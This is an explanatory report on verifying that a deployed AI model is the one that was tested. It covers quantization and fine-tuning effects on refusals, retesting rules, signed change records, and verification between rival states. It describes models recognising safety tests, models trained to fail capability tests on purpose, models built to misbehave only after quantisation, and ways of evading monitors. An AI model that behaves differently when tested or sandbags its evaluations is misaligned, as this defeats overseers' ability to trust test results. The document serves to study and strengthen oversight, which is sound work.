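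The experiments did not include language models, which cost far more to train, and few developers could afford thousands of full runs. But a developer could cheaply repeat the final stages of training to produce many versions of a model. If the versions' scores on a test of hacking skill followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of 20 would typically be between 5 and 6 points below the average. Choi and colleagues' seed rule would not prevent the developer from selecting that version, because the rule is designed to let the developer choose r and train again.

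Chou and colleagues propose pre-registration, which medical researchers already use for drug trials. Before training, the developer commits to a plan for which models it will train and how it will choose between them. An auditor with the code and data can then check that the submitted model is the one the developer should have chosen under the plan. Of the levels of access the researchers compared, only the combination of plan, code and data exposed selection. They reviewed 54 laws, guidelines and standards for models used in important decisions and found none that required it. The auditor would still need a way to find out whether the developer had trained models outside the plan.

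A fixed plan also suits a one-off analysis better than a commercial model that its developer keeps changing. Chou and colleagues recommend that developers of such models keep dated versions, so that anyone who disputes a decision can examine the version that produced it.

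## When does a test result stop applying to the deployed model?

Keeping dated versions of a model helps only if the evaluator knows which test results apply to which version. Suppose the evaluator has confirmed that the tested weights came from the declared run and that the developer deployed them. A month later, the developer compresses the weights to save money, trains them a little more, or connects the model to a new tool. Even if the developer declares the change, the evaluator has to decide whether the old result still applies. A result can also mislead when the model has not changed, because the developer prepared the model for the test questions or because the model behaves differently when tested.

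### Compressed copies

People who run a chat model on a laptop or phone usually run a 4-bit copy of the model its developer tested. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies. On 400 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0 per cent of the time and its copy 34.8 per cent. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so it was no better at recognising harm.

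Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction in a different test. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each harmful request and let the model continue. The original produced harmful content 18.0 per cent of the time and the copy 24.2 per cent. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

Some compressed copies of a model behave very differently from the original. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured 51 combinations of model and compression format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst was a copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 8 points higher than the original on quality and 68 points lower on refusals. Refusals changed by no more than 3 points in each of the four 8-bit copies, as scored by an AI judge.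 The largest models in the study had about 7 billion weights, so leading models may behave differently.

A developer can also compress only the KV cache, which stores the attention keys and values computed for earlier tokens. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts. With the cache at 3 bits, DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate fell from 51.9 to 32.8 per cent, LLaMA-3.1-8B's rose from 65.3 to 76.6 per cent, and Gemma-2-9B's barely changed. At 8 bits, all three models stayed within 1.5 percentage points of their original rates. The hash of the weights is the same in every case, so a commitment has to cover the precision of the cache as well.

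### Further training and new software

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, trained four models on harmless examples from up to five subjects and measured refusals on seven tests. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused less than before. The table gives the change in the average refusal rate, in percentage points, for the three subjects on which they trained every model:

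| Model | Mathematics | Programming | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 |

Training on programming cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78.1 to 13.6 per cent, but an evaluator who had seen only Qwen3-4B would have concluded that such training was harmless. All 16 changes used LoRA, so a developer could have shipped each one as a small adapter alongside an unchanged weights file.

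Measured safety also depends on the benchmark. One of the fine-tuned models refused 79.5 per cent of harmful requests on one benchmark and 22.1 per cent on another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model with 8 billion weights that, after training on mathematics, scored as safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

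New software around the model mostly affects what it can do. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent with a standard set of tools and instructions and 55.4 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 customer-service tasks with one set-up and 6 with another. Some of that difference may be chance, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11 tasks in one run and 13 when the researchers repeated the run exactly.

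Filters can also change, because many are themselves models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning such safety models on harmless data raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent.

### When to test again

The simplest rule is to retest after any change. Retesting would have caught every effect described so far, provided the developer declared the change. But a full evaluation is slow. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests of severe risks. At that pace, an evaluator could complete about twelve full evaluations a year, one after another. A developer that changed its system prompt every week would change it several times before each evaluation finished.

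An evaluator could instead retest only when the model has moved beyond some measured distance, but it is hard to choose what to measure. The size of the change to a model's weights doesn't reliably show how much its behaviour has changed. Kaya altered the weights by as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in shuffled or random patterns, and on average the models' behaviour hardly changed. When he kept the real rounding pattern but reversed its sign, the estimated effect reversed too. How well a model predicts ordinary text is also a poor measure. Applying half of the real rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B left its predictions almost unchanged, but the model complied with 5.8 points fewer jailbreaks. Kadadekar's results rule out text quality as a measure as well.

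The evaluator therefore has to measure the distance between the two versions in the behaviour they care about, which amounts to a small retest. They should compare overall rates, because individual answers are unstable. Even for Kaya's 8-bit copies, whose overall rate showed no measurable change, the verdict changed on 3 to 10 per cent of individual prompts. The sample also has to be large enough. If an evaluator gave each version a separate set of 100 jailbreaks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, too wide to detect Llama's 10-point change reliably. Kaya gave both versions the same 400 prompts, which reduced the margin to about 4 points.

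A quick screen might reduce the number of full retests. Kadadekar's screen looks at how a model words its refusals, such as how varied their openings are. It flagged all ten of the compressed copies whose refusals had fallen sharply while quality stayed about the same, and it cleared 23 of the 45 copies in the study. But Kadadekar designed the screen using those same copies, so it may work less well on others.

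Under a distance rule, the evaluator must also compare each new version with the last fully evaluated one. If the evaluator compared each version only with the previous version and allowed a 2-point drop each time, the refusal rate could fall 24 points in a year of monthly updates.

### What the EU code and company policies require

The EU code requires a developer to reassess a model if a change materially undermines the developer's earlier case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples include further training, additional tools and more computing power for each answer. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Developers must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and each update must log what changed and why.

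A new model can skip outside evaluation if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it does not score meaningfully higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, and no known difference, such as a change in safeguards, would materially raise the risk. The reference model must generally have completed the full assessment itself, which limits the gradual drift that a chain of small comparisons would allow.

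These rules work less well when the developer is dishonest. The developer makes the comparison itself, and low benchmark scores count in its favour, so a copy it had trained to score badly would meet the condition on scores. The rules are also looser for a model that only its developer uses. The developer must finish the assessment before releasing a change, but for other changes the code requires only an update within a reasonable time.

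Company policies have used similar triggers. In mid-2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model's effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in method, had grown fourfold, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A small update that only weakened refusals would not have met either condition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply as a result. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework*, a template for developers that draws mainly on the EU code, has separate sections on safely derived models and on reassessment after material changes.

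### Signed change records

Under a third rule, the developer keeps a signed record of every change to the tested model. *Atlas* (2025) describes software that hashes a model before and after each change and signs the result with a key generated in a secure enclave. Each record contains the hash of the previous record, so an evaluator can follow the chain back from the deployed model to confirm that it derives from the tested one.

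A signature alone does not prove that one file came from another. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest company can sign a tampered copy as easily as a faithful one. Unless an enclave carried out the change and attested to it, the evaluator has to repeat the change and compare hashes. For quantisation, Liu and Tsai write the calculation as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

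Q is the compressed copy, and T is the conversion program. W is the original weights, θ is the precision chosen for each part of the model, and C is a calibration file that shows which weights matter most. M covers the other components, such as the tokeniser, and E is the computing environment, including the processor and the program's build settings.

The evaluator needs all of these inputs, and publishers rarely provide them all. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face and found none that recorded the environment, partly because the file format has no field for it. The original weights and any calibration file were available in about three quarters of cases.

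They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these collections. Using only the public description pages, they reproduced one exactly. After they supplied a missing build setting and the precision of each part, they could reproduce seven. The build setting controls whether the processor calculates a × b + c with one rounding or two, which occasionally changes the stored value. In a controlled comparison, switching off the single-rounding method made the results identical on both types of machine. The change made one model only 0.06 per cent worse at predicting text.

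Small mismatches are worth eliminating because they can hide tampering. Liu and Tsai estimated that an evaluator who tolerated normal differences between machines could miss scattered alterations to about 0.2 per cent of the weights. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit. The developer also has to keep the calibration file, because regenerating it from the same data gave slightly different numbers. In one model, those differences changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights.

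For fine-tuning, exact replay or a zero-knowledge proof such as Akgül and colleagues' could provide the same link and form one entry in a chain of records. If nobody kept records, an evaluator with access to both sets of weights could look for signs of common descent. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) does this by separating patterns that independently trained models share from patterns particular to one model. This gives statistical evidence of descent but does not show exactly what the developer changed.

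A change can be harmful even if it is perfectly recorded. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and badly after quantisation. An evaluator who repeated the quantisation would get the same harmful copy, and the hashes would match.

The three rules work better together. An evaluator could require a signed record of every change and run quick automated tests after each one. It would repeat the full evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a result differed too much from that of the last fully tested version. The record would also help it choose the quick tests. For example, it might test refusals after a change to the cache, and would test what the model can do with a new tool after one is added.

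### Fresh questions for every test

A retest is of little use if the developer has prepared the model for the questions. Luck and colleagues showed this with a model that passed its audit but did badly on fresh questions, even though it was still the same model. Their remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh questions. This therefore has to happen before every retest as well as before the first test.

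Checking the training instead would not have solved the problem, because the company in the example trained its model correctly, but on data it had designed around the audit. Standard statistical tests did not reliably distinguish that data from the auditor's. Keeping most of the audit questions secret was not enough either, because the method still worked when the company knew only a small fraction of them.

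Once the developer has seen a set of questions, the auditor cannot safely reuse it, so frequent retesting requires many questions. With 10,000 questions per test, a model that passes could still be 4 points worse than the auditor's limit, and twelve retests a year would use 120,000 questions. Halving that margin to 2 points would take 40,000 questions per test.

For tests of dangerous abilities, evaluators may not be able to produce even 10,000 tasks. AISI's 32-step simulated cyberattack takes a lot of work to build, and nobody can draw thousands like it at random. With 100 tasks and a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the margin grows to 27 points. An evaluator with so few tasks has to rely more on keeping them secret. The EU code helps a little by forbidding developers to store or analyse outside evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

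### Volkswagen's emissions software

A product can also behave differently during a test even when the tested product is the one sold. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

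The laboratory cars ran the same software as customers' cars, so comparing the software would have revealed nothing. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

Regulators responded by making the tests harder to recognise. Within days of its accusation, the EPA told manufacturers that it might also test cars under other conditions that drivers could expect in normal use. In September 2017 the EU began requiring new types of car to pass a test on public roads, which it had been preparing since before the scandal. Road conditions vary and portable equipment is less precise, so the EU at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

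### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can learn to recognise a test without being programmed to. Neo Research, a safety-testing company in Singapore, gave Chinese models a test designed by Anthropic in which a fictional scenario threatens the model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen from almost nothing to near the level of US models in a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores of nearly 80 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and 60 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

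A model that can tell tests from real work could behave well only in tests, either because its developer trained it to or because it learned to by accident. But Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. A high score for test recognition may also mean that the scenario was implausible.

If a model behaves differently in deployment than in testing only because it receives different text, no identity check can detect the difference, because the weights are the same. The hash would match, the enclave would attest to the right model, and rerunning a deployed answer with the same random numbers would confirm that the committed model wrote it.

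Evaluators can make their tests more like real use, as the EU code requires. They can also read a random sample of answers produced in deployment to see how the model behaves there. They may already be collecting such a sample to check which model wrote the answers.

Sampling a deployed model's answers is less effective than road-testing a car, because a diesel engine pollutes on every journey while a model may misbehave only rarely. If a model misbehaved in one answer out of 100,000, an evaluator would have to read about 300,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen. A sample of ordinary use also shows little about dangerous abilities, since a model that could plan a cyberattack may never be asked to plan one.

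## What could two rival states check together?

A state that swaps models can use its police, its spies and its control over domestic companies to hide the swap. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart set three requirements for evaluations between such states. The evaluator must have the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets (chiefly the weights and the test questions), and the test must measure the ability that matters. They saw confirming the model's identity and protecting secrets mostly as narrow engineering problems, and good measurement as a long scientific effort.

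Scher and Thiergart proposed checking that the same model is trained, tested and deployed. The evaluator would repeat part of the training, hash the resulting weights, and compare the hash with those that secure enclaves report during the test and in deployment. They rated this as moderately feasible and expected it to take one to four years, which would mean late 2028 at the latest. Enclaves can now span several GPUs, which removes one obstacle they mentioned. But a state may still be able to break into chips it owns, and they warned that if nobody can repair existing hardware, reaching high confidence could take several more years.

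Unlike the trust-based evaluations of the time, their scheme does not depend on the developer's honesty, though the developer must take part. States could report their own test results straight away, but Scher and Thiergart thought this would provide very little confidence. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) likewise concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

### Six layers of verification

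Baker and colleagues considered how states could oversee AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They proposed six largely independent ways to do it, which they call layers:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
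| Network taps | Devices that both states have vetted copy the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did, and a trusted cluster checks that the declared work is real and adds up to that total | Technical problems remain, and the states must build the trusted cluster |
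| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that with several layers, some could catch what others miss. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that the holes don't line up. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were independent, at least one would expose it 87.5 per cent of the time. But some failures would coincide. For instance,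 a data centre that inspectors don't know about has no taps or sensors, and its owner will not hand over the chips' logs.

Researchers have begun to test parts of the technical layers. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil looped around a wire to measure the current flowing into a GPU. He trained a program to recognise the current patterns of a GPU that is idle or answering requests, and to raise an alarm at anything else. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which the GPU switched between hidden training and declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

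The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. An alarm could therefore prompt inspectors to check the declared work but could not justify an accusation. Secret training during the first recording, from which the monitor learns what permitted work looks like, is a worse problem. The monitor can then miss later training without raising any alarm on permitted work, so inspectors would have to supervise that recording. Kimpson's test also distinguished training from other work, which is easier than telling whether a GPU is running the tested model or a substitute.

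*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a network tap on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. The tap hashes everything that enters or leaves, and an auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash. This is meant to keep a state from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. Hashes cannot expose messages hidden in places such as the analogue properties of a signal, so the design includes a gateway that erases these hidden channels.

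Companies are also building pilots. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its own system, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to defeat. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including negative ones. Baker and colleagues called for this sort of testing because they expected states to be able to get round the technical layers until research had advanced substantially.

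### A facility both sides can trust

Some checks require running one state's model weights on the other state's test questions, and neither state will want to send its secrets to a building the other controls. Guards from both states can watch a shared building together, but the computers inside are harder to trust. Cankaya assumes that a state cannot trust any chip it did not make and assemble itself, even after inspecting it.

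Cankaya's design therefore does not need a chip that both states trust. In a simple version, each state would bring its own computers to a facility with no outside connection, and both sets would repeat the same calculation. The facility would release a short answer, such as "match" or "no match", only if the two sets agreed. A's computers alone could not deceive B, and A could inspect everything that left the building. Powerful chips would do the heavy calculation, while small, simple devices, which offer an attacker fewer openings, would compare the results and control what came out.

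Even one-word answers can leak secrets if somebody rigs them. A million yes-or-no answers can carry at most 125 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of a one-terabyte model, but that could be enough to describe a valuable training technique. The states would also need a plan for mismatches, which may be honest errors. Cankaya suggests they agree beforehand on a series of increasingly revealing investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

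Nobody has built such a facility for two rival states. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. Scher and Thiergart point out that it may still be difficult to ensure that a shared facility receives the right model. The states would therefore have to start checking before the weights arrive there.

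### One model, from training to use

Return to the example of two states that have agreed not to use any model able to carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, and call them A and B. A is about to train a new model, and B wants to check it. (When B trains a model, they swap roles.)

**Commitments during training.** State A commits to its data, code and settings before training begins, then to each checkpoint as the run saves it. Both states keep a log of these commitments. To cheat, State A has to train another model elsewhere or prepare a false history before it knows which parts State B will check.

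The two states could check a training run by repeating parts of it. After the run, B picks segments at random and always adds the last one. A brings the data and checkpoints for those segments to the joint facility, whose computers repeat them and report whether the results match. To cheat, a state would have to forge segments well enough to pass this check, or forge so few that the other state is unlikely to pick any. Nobody has yet shown that such checks work for reinforcement learning.

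The facility hashes the weights that A submits for testing and compares the hash with A's commitment to the final checkpoint. A could try to submit an earlier checkpoint that is also in the log, so the agreement has to specify the final checkpoint and treat any further training as producing a new model.

To test the model, B brings its simulated cyberattacks to the facility, which reports whether the model crossed the agreed limit. A's best way to cheat is to train the model to fail at these attacks, which it could do within the declared run so that the weights would still match. Scher and Thiergart note that a good test may require fine-tuning the model or examining its internal workings, and suggest having inspectors do this inside a jointly trusted data centre. B's inspectors might then recover a suppressed skill. But Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a test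 has brought out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system.

A's servers can load the deployed model in sealed enclaves and send B signed statements with the hash of its weights. Alternatively, A can commit to a log of all the model's answers and let the facility rerun a random sample. A would have to extract a key from a chip to defeat the enclaves, or keep some answers out of the log to defeat the sampling.

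| Step | What A reveals | What B reveals | What the states must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | When it trained and how many checkpoints it saved | Nothing | The hash function |
| Retraining | Whether the sampled segments match | Which segments it chose | The facility, and the tolerance for rounding |
| Matching | Whether the weights match | Nothing | The facility and the hash function |
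| Test | Whether the model crossed the limit | Its questions, but only inside the facility | The facility and the quality of the test |
| Deployment with enclaves | How many servers run the model, and on which chips | Which software it accepts | The chipmaker, the seals and the guards |
| Deployment with sampling | Roughly how much it uses the model | Which answers it chose | The facility, and that the log is complete |

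The test result is itself sensitive. B would learn from a detailed score how good A's model is at breaking into computers, so A would probably insist on a simple pass or fail. B might want the score so it can judge how far below the limit the model was. If they can't agree, the facility could report only which of a few broad ranges the score falls in.

### A second model outside the procedure

If A completes every step honestly, B learns a lot about one model but not whether A has another. A could train a stronger model on hidden chips, or copy the declared one and fine-tune it in secret. Training a leading model from scratch takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, but a single server with eight recent chips can run a model with a trillion weights. States therefore have a much better chance of detecting secret training than secret use.

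The main defence against secret training is chip accounting, in which inspectors register every AI chip and check that its use matches the declared work. But many chips are already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

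Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program identified every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be difficult.

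The harm a hidden site could do depends on the training limit the states have agreed on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. If each H100 chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach that limit in three days and 1,000 in a month. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which 10,000 chips would take about eight years to reach. A low limit therefore means inspectors must look for sites they can't recognise in satellite images, and better training methods will make small sites more dangerous over time.

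Secretly fine-tuning a copy takes far less computing than training from scratch, so chip accounting is a poor defence against it. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining a model's weights to a few closely monitored data centres. Over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second, A could send out a one-terabyte model in 28 hours. At 10 kilobytes a second this would take more than three years, but a connection that slow would let the model serve few users. Guards would also have to search staff, since a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a thumb. Confinement has to begin before the first checkpoint, because inspectors can't tell whether somebody made a copy earlier. Confinement also doesn't help if A fine-tunes a public model instead.

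Inspectors can demand to look inside a building they suspect, but they first need a reason to suspect it. If A had 3,000 small data centres and inspectors visited 150 at random, they would have a 5 per cent chance of visiting the one that mattered. A could also use a warehouse that wasn't on any list.

People who work on a secret project may reveal it. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Whistleblowers would need asylum and a way to report that their government couldn't monitor, and interviews would take place on neutral ground with guarantees of safety. If each person who knows about a project independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, a project known to 500 people has a 99 per cent chance of being exposed that year, and one known to 20 has an 18 per cent chance. The state would also pick its most loyal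 staff for a small team, which would lower the chance of exposure further.

Intelligence agencies can look for the effects of a hidden model as well as for the model itself. Widespread use of a far stronger AI in a country's economy or armed forces might be hard to conceal. But Scher and Thiergart write that its use in AI development and cyber operations may be difficult to detect, and cyber operations are what A and B agreed to limit. Spies could also steal a hidden model's weights, which would let B test the model directly, but B might be unable to show anyone the evidence without exposing its source.

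### Lessons from nuclear warheads

Arms inspectors have a similar problem. If a state promises to dismantle 100 warheads, inspectors want to know that the 100 objects are real warheads, but the state won't let them see how a warhead works. One solution is to compare each object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) describes a way to check that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Inspectors would fire neutrons through an object at a bank of detectors. The number that reaches each detector depends on the material in the way, so the raw counts would reveal secrets about the design. The owner therefore secretly preloads each detector with an agreed total minus the count that a genuine warhead would let through. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons reach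 one detector and 650 reach another, and the agreed total is 1,000, the owner preloads them with 700 and 350. A genuine warhead brings both to about 1,000, so the inspectors see a blank image. A fake that lets 400 neutrons reach the first detector brings its count to 1,100.

The owner could try to load the detectors to suit a fake, so the inspectors decide at random which bank of detectors to use on the template and which on the object. If the owner has prepared one bank for a fake, the inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of using it on the template, where the image will not be blank. The owner's chance of getting away with this five times in a row is about 3 per cent.

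The protocol shows only that the objects match the template, so if the template is a fake, 100 identical fakes will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the template at random from missiles in service, since a state that put fakes on those missiles would weaken its own defences. The inspectors would then have to guard the template for as long as they used it.

The comparison is much easier for AI models, because a hash shows whether two files are identical. Finding the first genuine template is still difficult, and the commitments and retraining in A and B's procedure are meant to solve this. B could also copy the nuclear inspectors and take the weights without warning from a randomly chosen server doing important work. But a server can load a different model in minutes, so B's inspectors would have to freeze the machine before A could react.

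The comparison with warheads fails because models can be copied. A state that deletes a model may still have a copy on a drive in a safe. Dismantling a warhead leaves a state with one fewer, and building another takes plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can try to track. Shavit warned that people can copy the weights of a forbidden model undetectably and run them on consumer chips. AI chips are a closer match for nuclear material, because few factories can make them and nobody can duplicate them for free. A developer may also release a new model every few months, and inspectors would need a new template each time.

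### Could states do this soon?

Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also outlines workable approaches, and argues that research now could make later agreements cheaper and less risky for national security. Better cryptography would also help. Anthropic suggests that its proofs of which model gave an answer could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. With such proofs, a state would not have to take its weights to a shared facility.

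These assessments assume that governments want an agreement and will grant access to their data centres to get one. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The draft treaty would gather AI chips at declared sites because its drafters consider current chips too insecure to govern remotely. They call gathering the chips the only feasible option at present, other than destroying existing stocks.

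States could make the task easier by forbidding training at monitored sites for a time. Inspectors would then only need to check that the chips were running approved models, and could skip the difficult retraining step for any model already approved. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into this approach. Checking that permitted training follows agreed limits is harder, but states that could do so would not have to stop training altogether.

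Official talks have not reached either option. In July 2026, leading figures in AI asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, which they said did not yet exist (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mention risks and benefits but not verification. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). The two presidents also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in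 charge of military AI*, 2026).

China may also lack an institution that could do B's job. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists many Chinese bodies with an interest in AI safety but finds none with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. It expects a flexible set of arrangements rather than one arms-control treaty. These would include technical exchanges on evaluation and would emerge over at least one or two years.

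Even advocates of a treaty consider one unlikely. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, published Plan A, in which the United States and China jointly regulate its development. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan assumes the political change it would need. He points out that its authors' individual estimates of the chance of such an outcome range from 3 to 15 per cent, and that they estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

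A joint trial would require much less trust than a treaty. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites while their governments were still negotiating how to verify limits on testing. The United States and China could similarly test the whole procedure on a small public model, from the first commitment to the last sampled answer. Because the weights would already be public, each side could try to cheat, and both could learn which attempts went undetected without risking a secret model.
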